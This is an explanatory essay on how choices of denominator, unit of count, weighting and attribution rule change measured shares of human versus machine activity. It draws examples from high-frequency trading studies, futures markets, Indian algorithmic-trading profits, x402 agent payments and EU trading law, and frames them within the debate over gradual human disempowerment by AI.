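# How the choice of denominator changes measured human participation as AI agents spread

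## What a participation share is and why people want to measure it

A participation share is the fraction of some total activity that a measurer credits to people or to machines. "Bots make up most web traffic" and "people approve every decision" both state participation shares. The denominator is the total, which is all page requests in the first example and all decisions in the second. Choosing a different denominator, or counting different things within it, can produce a very different fraction for the same activity.

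Much of the recent interest in such fractions comes from a worry about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the worry and argued for it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026 it had reached general news. CBS News covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, and Landymore (2026) then summarized it for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

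People could miss a gradual loss of agency because no single day would be alarming. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, discusses how people would know that they had begun to lose their agency. One possible way is to track the fraction of activities that people run, which should fall if people are withdrawing from that work.

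### The argument for watching human participation

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures now broadly produce what people want, though imperfectly, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to.

People keep institutions aligned with their interests in two ways. They influence them explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need human labour and thinking to work. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has reasons to educate them and avoid enraging them, and its police can refuse an order. A coffee drinker gets coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her labour too. Kulveit and colleagues think most of this influence is implicit, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent.

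The third step, which makes participation worth measuring, is that both mechanisms weaken if AI systems supply the labour and the thinking. A strike doesn't frighten an employer who has other workers available, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its voters. The historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue or similar income. It needs little tax from its citizens, who take less part in politics as a result, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This is decent evidence about the direction of the effect but weaker evidence about how far it would go, since oil states still staff their ministries and armies with people.

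The rest of the argument is about why the drift would be hard to stop. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others. For example, companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that tries to repair the economy by handing out AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over the citizens who receive it. If enough systems drift together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to secure their own survival. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system plots it, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to a firm that doesn't.

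Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, and the prosperity can hide the shift. This is the best reason to measure shares, since a graph of household income would show nothing wrong. *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, lists a common objection, that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. For example, if an economy grows from 100 units to 500 while the human share falls from 60% to 20%, people still go from 60 units to 100. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether one cares about people's purchasing power or their influence over the economy.

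Other critics doubt that people's share would shrink. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the capital and so receive the income. The notes treat the concentration of power among a few people as the more likely danger. They estimate that scenarios in which every human loses power, even though AI systems do what their developers intend, are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They add that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence.

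These disputes affect measurement even if nobody settles them. If the critics are right about capital, labour's share of income could fall to zero while the human share of ownership stayed at 100%, and the two measures would suggest opposite conclusions. If they are right about concentration, a share that lumps all people together would stay high while nearly everyone lost influence to a few owners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has the same problem, since it scores effective human agency from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that the score does not show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest. On delegation, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that everyone might use AI to write all of their code without being disempowered in any important sense. AI adoption can therefore rise for good reasons as well as bad ones.

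### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The economic ones are labour's share of GDP, AI's share (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI, and the number and depth of people's relationships with AI. The political indicators are less precise. They cover how complex legislation has become (a proxy for whether people can understand it), AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well ordinary democratic mechanisms still work.

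The list is sensible, but there is no agreed way to measure most of its entries. The follow-up post leaves open which indicators to use, how to approximate them, and how to act on them without people gaming the numbers. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, has since launched to collect such indicators in one place. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) instead recommends tracking the human makeup of "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle an outcome whatever the others do.

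Published figures for labour's share of income differ, even though statisticians have tracked it for decades. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP and describe it as stable for over a century. The official figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. For the third quarter, the Commerce Department put workers' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, as Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported.

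Most of the spread between these figures probably comes from differences in definition. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025), a page from the Federal Reserve's public database, defines labour's share as a sector's labour compensation divided by its output in current dollars, so each sector has its own labour share. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the share for nonfarm business, which excludes farms and government, whereas gross domestic income covers the whole economy. The claim that workers now get less than half is therefore true only for some denominators.

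The chart in Phillips's article also gives reason for caution about attributing the fall in labour's share to AI. Labour's share of nonfarm business income fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but most of that fall happened before AI agents were available, and the share had already been between 54% and 57% for most of the years since 2010.

AI's share of GDP is harder to measure because national accounts don't record it separately. When someone pays for work done by an AI system, the money goes to the owners of the system and the chips. An economist might therefore attribute a large share of GDP to AI based on the output it produces, but would attribute none to it based on the income it receives.

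The other economic and cultural indicators each rest on a word that hides a choice of this sort.

People's share of major decisions depends on which decisions count as major. For example, if a company's software makes 990 price changes worth $1,000 each and its managers sign ten contracts worth $1 million each, people make 1% of all decisions. If only decisions above $100,000 are major, people make 100% of them. If each decision is weighted by its dollar value, people's share is 91%.

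When people and AI both take part, the word "primarily" determines which gets the credit, and it reduces a range of arrangements to a yes or a no. A business questionnaire can lose similar detail. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scheme for scoring how far companies have adopted AI, asks what share of recurring decisions is "AI assisted or automated". One answer is 10–30%, with AI recommending and a human approving. The next is 30–55%, automated but with a human able to override, and the top answer is more than 55%, fully automated, with people looking only at exceptions. The scale assumes that human control falls as AI involvement rises, so none of these answers fits a company where AI makes recommendations on 80% of decisions and a person approves every one.

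Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used grades instead of a count when it looked for disempowerment in people's conversations with the model. Its classifiers rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three dimensions. Counting decisions "primarily" made by AI requires a cutoff somewhere between someone who asks whether to send a message now and someone who delegates every decision.

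How much of an agent's spending counts as unsupervised depends on how supervision is defined. For example, an agent might order office supplies under a monthly limit that a manager set in January, with the manager glancing at the statement every few weeks. All of that spending is unsupervised if supervision means approving each purchase beforehand, but none of it is if supervision means that a person set the limit and could cancel the arrangement.

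Counting only "widely-consumed" works excludes those below some audience size, which is sensible if most of what machines publish goes unread. But the threshold could be a thousand readers or ten million. The term also leaves open whether a song with a billion listeners counts the same as one that barely qualified.

### The formula and its four choices

All of these shares have the same form:

> human share = sum of (weight × human credit) ÷ sum of weights

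The sums include every item in the count. Each item's human credit ranges from 0, if it belongs entirely to machines, to 1, if it belongs entirely to people. Its weight is how much it contributes to the total. If people and machines together receive all the credit, the machine share is 1 minus the human share.

Anyone who uses the formula has to make four choices, whether or not they notice making them:

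1. **Which activity to include.** All corporate decisions or only the major ones; the whole economy or only nonfarm business.
2. **The unit of count**, meaning the thing that counts as one. It could be an order, a trade, a page request, an account or a decision.
3. **The weight.** Items can count one each, or by money value, or by number of viewers.
4. **The attribution rule**, which credits an item to a person or a machine when both took part.

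The attribution rule is the least visible of the four, and probably the hardest to pin down. Suppose an AI system drafts ten reports, a person revises them, and everyone agrees that the AI did 60% of the work on each. Splitting the credit proportionally gives a human share of 40%, but giving all the credit to whichever side did more gives a share of zero for the same work. The word "primarily" implies the second rule.

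The rule can also credit whoever started a task (initiation), whoever carried it out (execution), or whoever gave the last consent before it took effect (final approval). The choice makes no difference when one person does everything, but it changes the result when humans and AI share the work. Such shared work may be common. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the research paper behind Anthropic's ratings, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

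### Automated, AI and agent

The machine side of a share needs to be defined as carefully as the human side. "Automated" covers anything that a program runs, including a script that pays the rent each month. "AI" is narrower and covers only activity run by a learned model, such as a spam filter trained on old messages. "Agent" is narrower still and means an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as searching for flights, comparing prices and booking one.

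Each category is a subset of the one before, so a figure for automated activity is only an upper limit on the other two. Suppose programs make 60 of every 100 requests to a website, learned models run 15 of those 60, and agents account for 5 of the 15. Then "60% of traffic is automated" and "5% comes from agents" are both right, but "60% of traffic is AI" is wrong by a factor of four. The questionnaire's phrase "AI assisted or automated" makes this mistake easy to make. Confusing automation with AI also makes old changes look new. As Kulveit and colleagues note, businesses had already handed some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation to algorithms.

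Distinguishing humans, software agents and robots doesn't produce a count of each. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes this distinction and tests whether economic action is shifting among the three. Its evidence is AI investment, adoption by firms, robot stocks, the energy demand of computing, and changes in the labour market. These are reasonable signs that something is changing, but they are mostly inputs, and a company can spend heavily on agents that do very little.

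### One purchase, five shares

An invented example illustrates all four choices. A person asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes. The agent loads 60 web pages to compare shops and prices. The person looks at 5 pages herself, chooses an $80 pair and confirms the order, and the agent then pays.

| Unit of count | Weight | Who gets the credit | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page load | One each | Whoever loaded the page | 5 of 65, or 7.7% |
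| Payment | One each | Whoever executed it | 0 of 1, or 0% |
| Instruction | One each | Whoever gave it | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Approval | One each | Whoever gave it | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Payment | Money value | Whoever's money it was | $80 of $80, or 100% |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The shop's engineers care about page loads, because their servers have to answer every one. A bank that looks for suspicious behaviour at the checkout wants to know what executed the payment. The instruction shows who wanted the shoes, the approval shows who had the last chance to stop the purchase, and the money shows whose budget the $80 came from.

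The two payment rows differ in both weight and attribution rule, but only the rule changes the result. Weighting the payment by its value while still crediting whoever executed it gives $0 of $80, which is again 0%. Weight has no effect here because there is only one purchase, but it could matter a good deal across a thousand purchases of different sizes.

The page-load figure also depends heavily on how the agent works. A more thorough agent that loads 600 pages would lower the human share to 0.8%, while one that goes straight to the right shop and loads 5 would raise it to 50%. In each case, the person still asks, looks at 5 pages and confirms.

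Two ways of combining these measures into one number would remove the disagreement, but it is hard to think of a question that either result would answer. Pooling all the events (65 page loads, one instruction, one approval and one payment) gives a human share of 7 in 68, or about 10%. Averaging the five rows of the table gives about 62%.

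## Counting orders, trades or money in markets

Exchanges record every order they receive, so researchers can count the same trading in several units and compare the results. That makes markets a good place to see how much the denominator matters.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, such as "buy 100 shares at €20 or less". It waits on the exchange until somebody accepts the price or the sender cancels it. A trade happens when a buy order meets a sell order, and the value traded is the price times the number of shares. Suppose a program posts 50 orders, each to sell 100 shares, cancels 49 of them, and sells at €20 to a person who sent a single order. This produces 51 orders, 49 cancellations, one trade and €2,000 of value traded. The program sent 98% of the orders but was only one of the two parties to the trade.

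High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading at very high speed, with many orders that the sender soon changes or cancels. It is one part of algorithmic trading, which also includes much slower programs.

### European shares in May 2013

Regulators wanted to know how much HFT there was, especially after the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) measured it for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. The figures long predate today's AI agents, but the study is still useful because it counted the same trading in three units and identified HFT in two ways.

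The study covered one month of trades and order messages from 12 trading venues for 100 stocks from nine countries. The stocks were chosen at random within bands of size and activity, and the companies ranged in value from €18 million to €122 billion. The data included 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages (new orders, changes and cancellations), or about 43 messages per trade.

One way to identify HFT was to list the firms that do it. Bouveret and colleagues labelled 20 of 394 trading groups as HFT firms, using company websites, press articles and industry events and sometimes asking supervisors, and counted everything those groups did as HFT. The other way was a speed test. If the quickest 10% of a firm's order changes and cancellations in a stock took less than 100 milliseconds, all of the firm's trading in that stock counted as HFT, whatever kind of firm it was.

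| How HFT is identified | Share of value | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm list | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Speed test, all firms | 43% | 49% | 76% |
| Speed test, HFT firms only | 19% | 25% | 55% |
| Speed test, investment banks only | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Speed test, other firms only | 2% | 2% | 1% |

(The last three rows split up the overall speed-test figures, and don't always add up to them because of rounding.)

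So the measured HFT share of the same month's trading ranged from 24% to 76%. By either method, the overall HFT share is higher when counting trades than when counting value, because HFT trades are smaller than average. It is higher still when counting orders, because high-frequency traders send more orders per trade than other traders do.

The firm list gives a lower bound because it leaves out the HFT desks of investment banks. Banks accounted for 61% of value traded, and about a third of their trading passed the speed test. The fastest quarter of the banks changed or cancelled orders more quickly than the typical HFT firm. The list also overcounts a little, since an HFT firm may do some slower trading. But trading that passed the speed test made up 19 of the list's 24 percentage points, so the omission is almost certainly the bigger error.

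The speed test probably gives an upper bound, for the opposite reason. A bank may have a fast desk that trades for the bank itself and a slow one that buys shares for pension funds. If the fast desk sends enough orders to make up the quickest 10% of the bank's orders, the pension funds' purchases also count as HFT. The test can also miss HFT when fast orders are too small a part of a firm's total, but Bouveret and colleagues judged overcounting more likely.

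These bounds hold for the whole sample but sometimes fail for a single exchange. In Milan, the firm list put HFT at 25% of value and the speed test put it at 20%, so the upper bound was below the lower one. In Madrid, no HFT firm was a direct member of the exchange, and the firm list gave 0% while the speed test gave 32%.

The speed test also depends on a cutoff that nobody can derive from theory. HFT was 37% of value traded with a cutoff of 50 milliseconds and 60% with a cutoff of 500 milliseconds, a wider gap than the one between the two methods.

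The direction of a change can depend on the method. A German law on HFT took effect on 15 May 2013, in the middle of the sample. HFT's share of value on the German exchange then fell from 23% to 19% by the firm list, but rose from 34% to 36% by the speed test. The sample covers only two weeks on either side of that date, which is too short to judge the law, and Bouveret and colleagues saw no clear pattern. But someone using only one method could easily have reported that the law had succeeded or failed, depending on which method they used.

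Subtracting any of these figures from 100% does not give the human share, because what remains after HFT includes all the slower algorithms. For example, when a pension fund wants a million shares, its broker may use a program to buy them in small pieces over the day so as not to push up the price. That trading is automated, but it needn't be high-frequency. The study has no estimate of the human share.

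### Converting a share of money into a share of orders

The gap between the columns of the table follows a simple rule. Suppose that machines handle a fraction v of the value traded and everyone else handles 1 − v. Suppose also that for each euro they trade, machines produce k times as many events (orders, say) as the others do. If the others produce r events per euro and the market trades V euros in all, the machines produce k × r × v × V events and the others produce r × (1 − v) × V. Both r and V cancel when the machines' events are divided by the total, which leaves the machine share of events, p:

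> p = kv ÷ (kv + 1 − v)

The rule looks neater in odds. The odds of a share are the share divided by what is left over, so a share of 75% has odds of 3. Dividing p by 1 − p gives:

> p ÷ (1 − p) = k × v ÷ (1 − v)

or, in words, odds(event share) = k × odds(value share).

For the firm list, the odds are 24 ÷ 76 = 0.316 for value and 58 ÷ 42 = 1.381 for orders, so k is about 4.4. The speed test gives odds of 0.754 and 3.167, so k is about 4.2. The percentages are rounded, so the difference between 4.4 and 4.2 may be due to rounding. The two methods' estimates of HFT's share of value differ by 19 points, but under both, HFT placed a bit over four times as many orders per euro traded as other traders. For trades instead of orders, k is only 1.4 and 1.3, so most of the excess is in orders that never led to a trade.

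With k at 4.3, machines that handle 10% of the money send 32% of the orders, and machines that handle half of the money send 81%. The gap between their share of orders and their share of money is widest, at about 35 percentage points, when they handle about a third of the money. European HFT in 2013 was close to that point, which is partly why it was so easy to quote different figures for it.

A share of orders can also change while the amount of money traded stays the same. If the firms on the HFT list had doubled their orders per euro traded but traded as much as before, their share of orders would have risen from 58% to 73%. An exchange could bring that share down again by charging for cancellations, without any increase in trading by people.

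Applying one market's k to another would be risky. The same calculation on each venue's speed-test figures gives a k of about 2 in Madrid and nearly 30 in Dublin. The k for the pooled data is higher than the k for 11 of the 12 venues, probably because HFT was concentrated on venues where everybody sent a lot of orders per euro, so pooling mixes differences between traders with differences between venues.

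Orders are also a weak unit because one intention can produce several of them. A trader who wants 1,000 shares may post the same order on several venues and cancel the rest once one is filled. ESMA found that 20% of orders across European venues were duplicates of this kind, according to Next Finance's *Multi-venue trading increases liquidity in EU equity markets despite duplicate orders*.

### One side of a trade or both

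Trades are harder to classify than orders because every trade has a buyer and a seller, and one may be a program while the other is a person.

Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, separated these cases using data from the Chicago exchange operator CME. They were economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and their unit of count was the contract, so a trade of 50 contracts counted fifty times as much as a trade of one. For the E-mini S&P 500, a future on an index of large US companies, they found the following split between November 2016 and October 2018:

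| Who traded | Share of volume |
|---|---|
| Programs on both sides | 55.3% |
| A program on one side, manual trading on the other | 35.1% |
| Manual trading on both sides | 8.9% |

The small remainder traded outside the electronic market. The machine share in this table could be 55.3% (trades between programs), 90.4% (trades with a program on at least one side) or 72.9% (programs' share of all sides). Haynes and Roberts gave the last figure for automated trading, which equals the two-program share plus half of the mixed share.

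In corn futures, programs were on at least one side of 75.9% of the volume, and manual traders were on at least one side of 67.3%. It was therefore accurate to say that most corn trading involved a machine, and also that most of it involved a person.

Counting trades with a program on at least one side makes the machine share look high very early, leaving it little room to rise later. If orders met at random, programs with half of all sides would take part in 75% of trades, and programs with 73% of sides would take part in 93%. In the E-mini, the share of volume with a program on at least one side rose only from 89.9% in the two years to October 2016 to 90.4% in the two years to October 2018, while the share with a manual trader on at least one side fell from 49.2% to 44.0%. The manual share is the better measure of whether people are withdrawing from an activity.

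E-mini volume fell from 891 million contracts to 795 million between those periods. Programs traded less than before, but their share of the sides rose from 70.3% to 72.9% because manual traders cut back faster.

The choice of market matters at least as much as the choice of side. Programs did 84.4% of the trading in currency futures, 55.5% in agricultural futures and none in electricity futures, which traded entirely outside the electronic market.

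### Later figures and their definitions

ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), which reviews rules under the EU's main law on financial markets, gives a figure of about 60% for HFT in European shares. It uses 2018 and 2019 data from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. HFT may have grown a lot since the 2013 figures of 24% and 43%, but the definition also changed. The newer figure uses the legal definition of HFT, which requires a fast connection, no human involvement in individual orders, and a high message rate. A firm must average at least two messages a second in one security or four a second across all securities, counting only those that trade actively.

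ESMA found very different patterns outside shares. There was hardly any HFT in bonds, but other algorithmic trading went from almost nothing to around 80% of bond trading by the third quarter of 2019. The rise was so abrupt that a change at a few large venues, or in what they reported, seems more plausible than a change across the whole market. In derivatives (contracts such as futures, whose value depends on something else), about 70% of trading was still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019.

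Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimated that algorithms did about 85% of trading in listed shares, 94% in futures on the main Australian share index and 46% in three-year government bond futures. ASIC didn't specify whether these are shares of orders, trades or money, and the difference could be large. If the 85% referred to orders, and k were 4.3 as in European HFT, algorithms would account for only 57% of the money, though there is no reason to think that k is the same in Australia.

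In India, algorithms accounted for more than half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on its rival BSE, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* (2025). *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) put co-location at a record 43.4% of the National Stock Exchange's share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026. Co-location means renting space for a computer beside the exchange's own machines, which saves a little time on every order.

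Co-location is easy to measure, since the exchange knows who rents the space, but it isn't a good stand-in for either HFT or algorithmic trading. As Bouveret and colleagues had warned, it overstates HFT because brokers also co-locate to handle their clients' orders. It also misses programs that run elsewhere, so it understates algorithmic trading.

None of these official figures separates AI from other automation, so ASIC's estimate does not show that AI does 85% of share trading.

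### Profits and positions

Money can also be measured as traders' profits. In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a study for SEBI, India's markets regulator, Patankar and Rath (2026) found that "algo entities" made 99% of the gross profit that foreign investors and proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) earned from futures and options on Indian shares. SEBI's earlier study, *Analysis of Profits & Losses in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY22-FY24)*, had put the shares at 97% for foreign investors and 96% for proprietary traders in the year to March 2024.

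An algo entity is anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order during the year. A fund that used a program once in April and traded by hand until the following March would have all its profit credited to algorithms. The 99% is therefore an upper limit on what algorithms earned, and the true figure could be much lower.

Counting entities gives much lower shares. In the year to March 2026, 86% of the foreign investors and 47% of the proprietary traders were algo entities. That 47% made nearly all of the proprietary traders' profit. Firm size might explain much of this, since a big firm is more likely both to make large profits and to have used an algorithm at least once.

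Traders classed as algorithmic do not always make money. About 15% of the 8.4 million individual traders were counted as algo entities, and as a group they lost around ₹517 billion over two years, or 30% of all individuals' losses. Many of them may never have chosen to use an algorithm. Patankar and Rath point out that the count includes people whose broker's program closed their positions near the end of the day.

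Profit also has a mathematical problem as a denominator. Before costs, one derivatives trader's gain is another's loss, so profits across the whole market add up to about zero, and shares of that total are meaningless. The 99% figure can be calculated only because it covers two groups that profited overall.

Traders' measured shares also depend on how long they hold their positions. In Indian equity derivatives, proprietary desks made up about 60% of turnover and foreign investors only about 7%, but foreign investors held between a quarter and a third of open interest (contracts still outstanding at the end of the day). Haynes and Roberts saw a similar division in US futures, where large automated traders often closed a position within a minute and manual traders held theirs for much longer. Counting turnover therefore gives a lot of weight to traders who own very little at any given moment.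 In shares, this seriously distorts measures of influence, because mostly long-term owners vote on how a company is run.

### Payments by AI agents

Payments by AI agents are much newer than automated trading and involve much smaller sums. The best data come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web resources. The software requests a resource, the server returns a price, and the software repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary then records the payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can inspect. Nearly all the payments use a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar.

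In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. These totals measure automated payments at best, because an ordinary script can leave the same record as an agent.

Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total by about half, to $25.6 million. He then applied a permissive test and a strict one to the rest. Payers passed the permissive test if their payments averaged under a dollar and varied in price. To pass the strict test, they also had to maintain that pattern for months and either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller.

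Agents made 7.5% of the remaining payments by value (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict test. These amounts are 3.6% and 0.3% of the original $52.7 million.

Both tests rest on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts pay the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss single-purpose agents, which could buy from one service all day. They could also count scripts that pay varying prices as agents, so even the permissive figure isn't a firm upper limit.

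Analysts don't agree on the total either. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data company Artemis, gives $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments up to April 2026, after removing fake and test activity. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents each. CryptoRank reported an unadjusted Artemis count of more than $335 million from December 2025. That is over six times Hodge's total, although his covers nine more months. Hodge counted only payments through known intermediaries, which might account for some of the difference.

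### Payments that people make to themselves

Much of the unadjusted activity is artificial. Vaughn, writing for the news site Forkast, reported an Artemis estimate that self-dealing and wash trading, both cheap ways to make a service look busy, made up about half of x402 transactions. In self-dealing, one wallet acts as both buyer and seller, while in wash trading, the money goes to a seller and then cycles back.

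Artificial payments distort the money total more than the transaction count. In the Artemis figures from December 2025, they made up 48% of transactions but 81% of the money. That gives a k of about 0.2 in the odds formula, which means the average artificial payment was more than four times as large as the average real one. This is the reverse of HFT, where the machines' share was highest in the count.

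The estimates vary a lot from month to month. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* puts the average artificial share of transactions at 64% between November 2025 and February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day. Artemis doesn't publish its full method, because people who inflate their numbers could use it to avoid detection, so outsiders can't check the adjusted figures.

Whether agent payments are growing also depends on whether we count dollars or transactions. x402's adjusted dollar volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and had fallen 77% by May 2026, while the number of transactions had recovered to 2.89 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. In August, Cryptopolitan (2026) put the average transfer at just under 4 cents, down from tens of cents in late 2025.

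Most payments on a protocol can be tiny even when larger ones carry most of the money. The blockchain analysts Chainalysis found that payments above $1 grew from 49% of the money moved on x402 to about 95% by early 2026, as reported in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. For example, if 99 payments are for one cent and one is for $19, the average is about 20 cents, but the single large payment makes up about 95% of the total.

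Spending is also concentrated, with about 4,000 wallets making roughly 90% of the adjusted spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. One person can own many wallets and one wallet can serve many agents, so the number of wallets doesn't show how many people or agents are buying things.

### From payments to "agent GDP"

Dividing these sums by the output of the whole economy gives a very poor estimate of "agent GDP", the share of economic output that agents produce, because payments and output are different things. Visa's $15.0 million is about one part in two million of the roughly $30 trillion of goods and services that the United States produces a year. Read as agent GDP, that share would mean that agents contribute essentially nothing.

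Payment records leave out most of the work agents do. Suppose an agent pays 14 cents for some data and uses it to write a report that a client buys for $500 by bank transfer. The x402 record contains the 14 cents but not the $500. An agent that writes software for its owner's company may not pay anyone, in which case it wouldn't appear in the record however much it produced.

Counting payments by value can also overstate what agents produce. Visa distinguishes small payments between programs from purchases that an agent makes on a person's behalf, such as a flight. If an agent books a $600 flight, it handles $600, but the airline produces the flight and the agent contributes only the booking, which might be worth a few dollars.

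Money can also be counted more than once when it passes through a chain of agents. Suppose a client pays one agent $1.00, which pays a second agent 80 cents, which pays a third 50 cents. The payments add up to $2.30, but the client has received only $1.00 worth of service. GDP avoids this double counting by using value added, which is what each producer sells minus what it buys from others. Here the three agents add 20, 30 and 50 cents, assuming the third buys nothing.

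An estimate of agent GDP would therefore need the value added in every task where agents took part, and a rule for dividing it between agents and people. Better payment data could help measure the value added, but not decide how to divide it.

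## Crediting a trade to a person or a program

Haynes and Roberts classed each side of a trade as either manual or automated, but people and programs often share the work on one side. Suppose a program at a pension fund flags a Spanish utility's shares as cheap. The fund's manager reads the company's accounts and decides to buy 500,000 shares. Her dealer picks an execution algorithm, a program that carries out a large order in small pieces, and sets it to pay no more than €12 a share and finish by the end of the day. The algorithm then sends 900 small orders, choosing the time, size and price of each. Another program, a router, sends each order to whichever exchange has the best price, and the exchange's computer matches it with a seller.

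A program generated the idea, the manager decided to invest, and programs set the times and prices, routed the orders and executed them. The purchase counts as a person's if credit goes to whoever decided to buy, and as a program's if credit goes to whatever sent the orders. EU law uses both conventions, for different purposes.

### One automated stage is enough

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Under a supplementary regulation, which ESMA quotes in its 2021 review, human intervention counts as limited or absent if a program makes the decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating,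 routing or executing an order. The pension fund's purchase is therefore algorithmic, even though a person decided to make it.

The definition excludes systems that only route orders, which seems odd given a rule that lists routing as one of the stages. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes simple routers, which only pick the exchange, from smart routers, which also determine something else about the order, such as its size. Of the two, only smart routers make the trading algorithmic.

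In the briefing, ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines the orders' parameters, even at firms that require a trader to authorise each order before it goes out. A firm's human share could therefore be zero even if people approved every order it sent.

As an exception, ESMA (2017) advised that trading is not algorithmic if a program only draws a trader's attention to an opportunity and the execution isn't algorithmic either. If the fund had bought its shares by hand, the program's tip wouldn't have made the trade algorithmic. Regulators wrote the rule because they worry about programs that flood an exchange with duplicate or mistaken orders, not to measure human influence. A program that can't send orders doesn't pose that risk.

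Such a broad definition pushes the machine share towards 100%. ESMA's briefing describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception. An opinion post on the financial technology site Finextra had predicted that close to 100% of share trades would be labelled algorithmic, because almost every trader uses some automatic help, such as a stop order that triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level. The post argued that such a figure would reflect people using the tools available to them rather than machines taking over. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out that many investment managers have no direct connection to a trading venue, so ESMA's remark probably fits brokers and dealers better.

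Counting firms gives lower figures. According to ESMA's 2021 review, typically 42% to 60% of member firms on the largest EU venues had notified regulators that they traded algorithmically, and fewer than 10% had on some regional exchanges. As with the "algo entities" in India, a firm counts even if it has only one algorithm and rarely uses it.

### Separate names for the decision and the execution

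EU law also requires firms to report their trades to regulators. *Transaction Reporting* (2016), the relevant part of the law, requires each firm to identify the people and algorithms responsible for the investment decision and, separately, those responsible for the execution. This is meant to help catch market abuse, since an investigator who suspects manipulation needs to know who or what was responsible for a trade.

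The investment decision goes in field 57 of the report and the execution in field 59. ESMA's *RTS 22* (2015), the draft of the detailed rules, defines the investment decision as the decision to buy or sell a specific security or contract. Execution covers the choice of venue, the firm to pass the order to, and any other conditions of carrying it out. Timing, price and routing therefore go under execution, and no field records who had the idea for the trade.

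Together, the two fields give four combinations:

| | A person executes | A program executes |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides to invest | A manual trade; a trader acting on a program's signal | A pension fund using an execution algorithm |
| A program decides to invest | A dealer typing in the orders on a model's buy list | A market-making program |

(A market maker continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference.)

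Under the any-stage rule, only trades in the top-left cell count as human. The boundary between that cell and the one below it is blurry. A trader who acts on 99 of every 100 signals works much like a dealer with a buy list, although the trader, unlike the dealer, is supposed to decide for herself.

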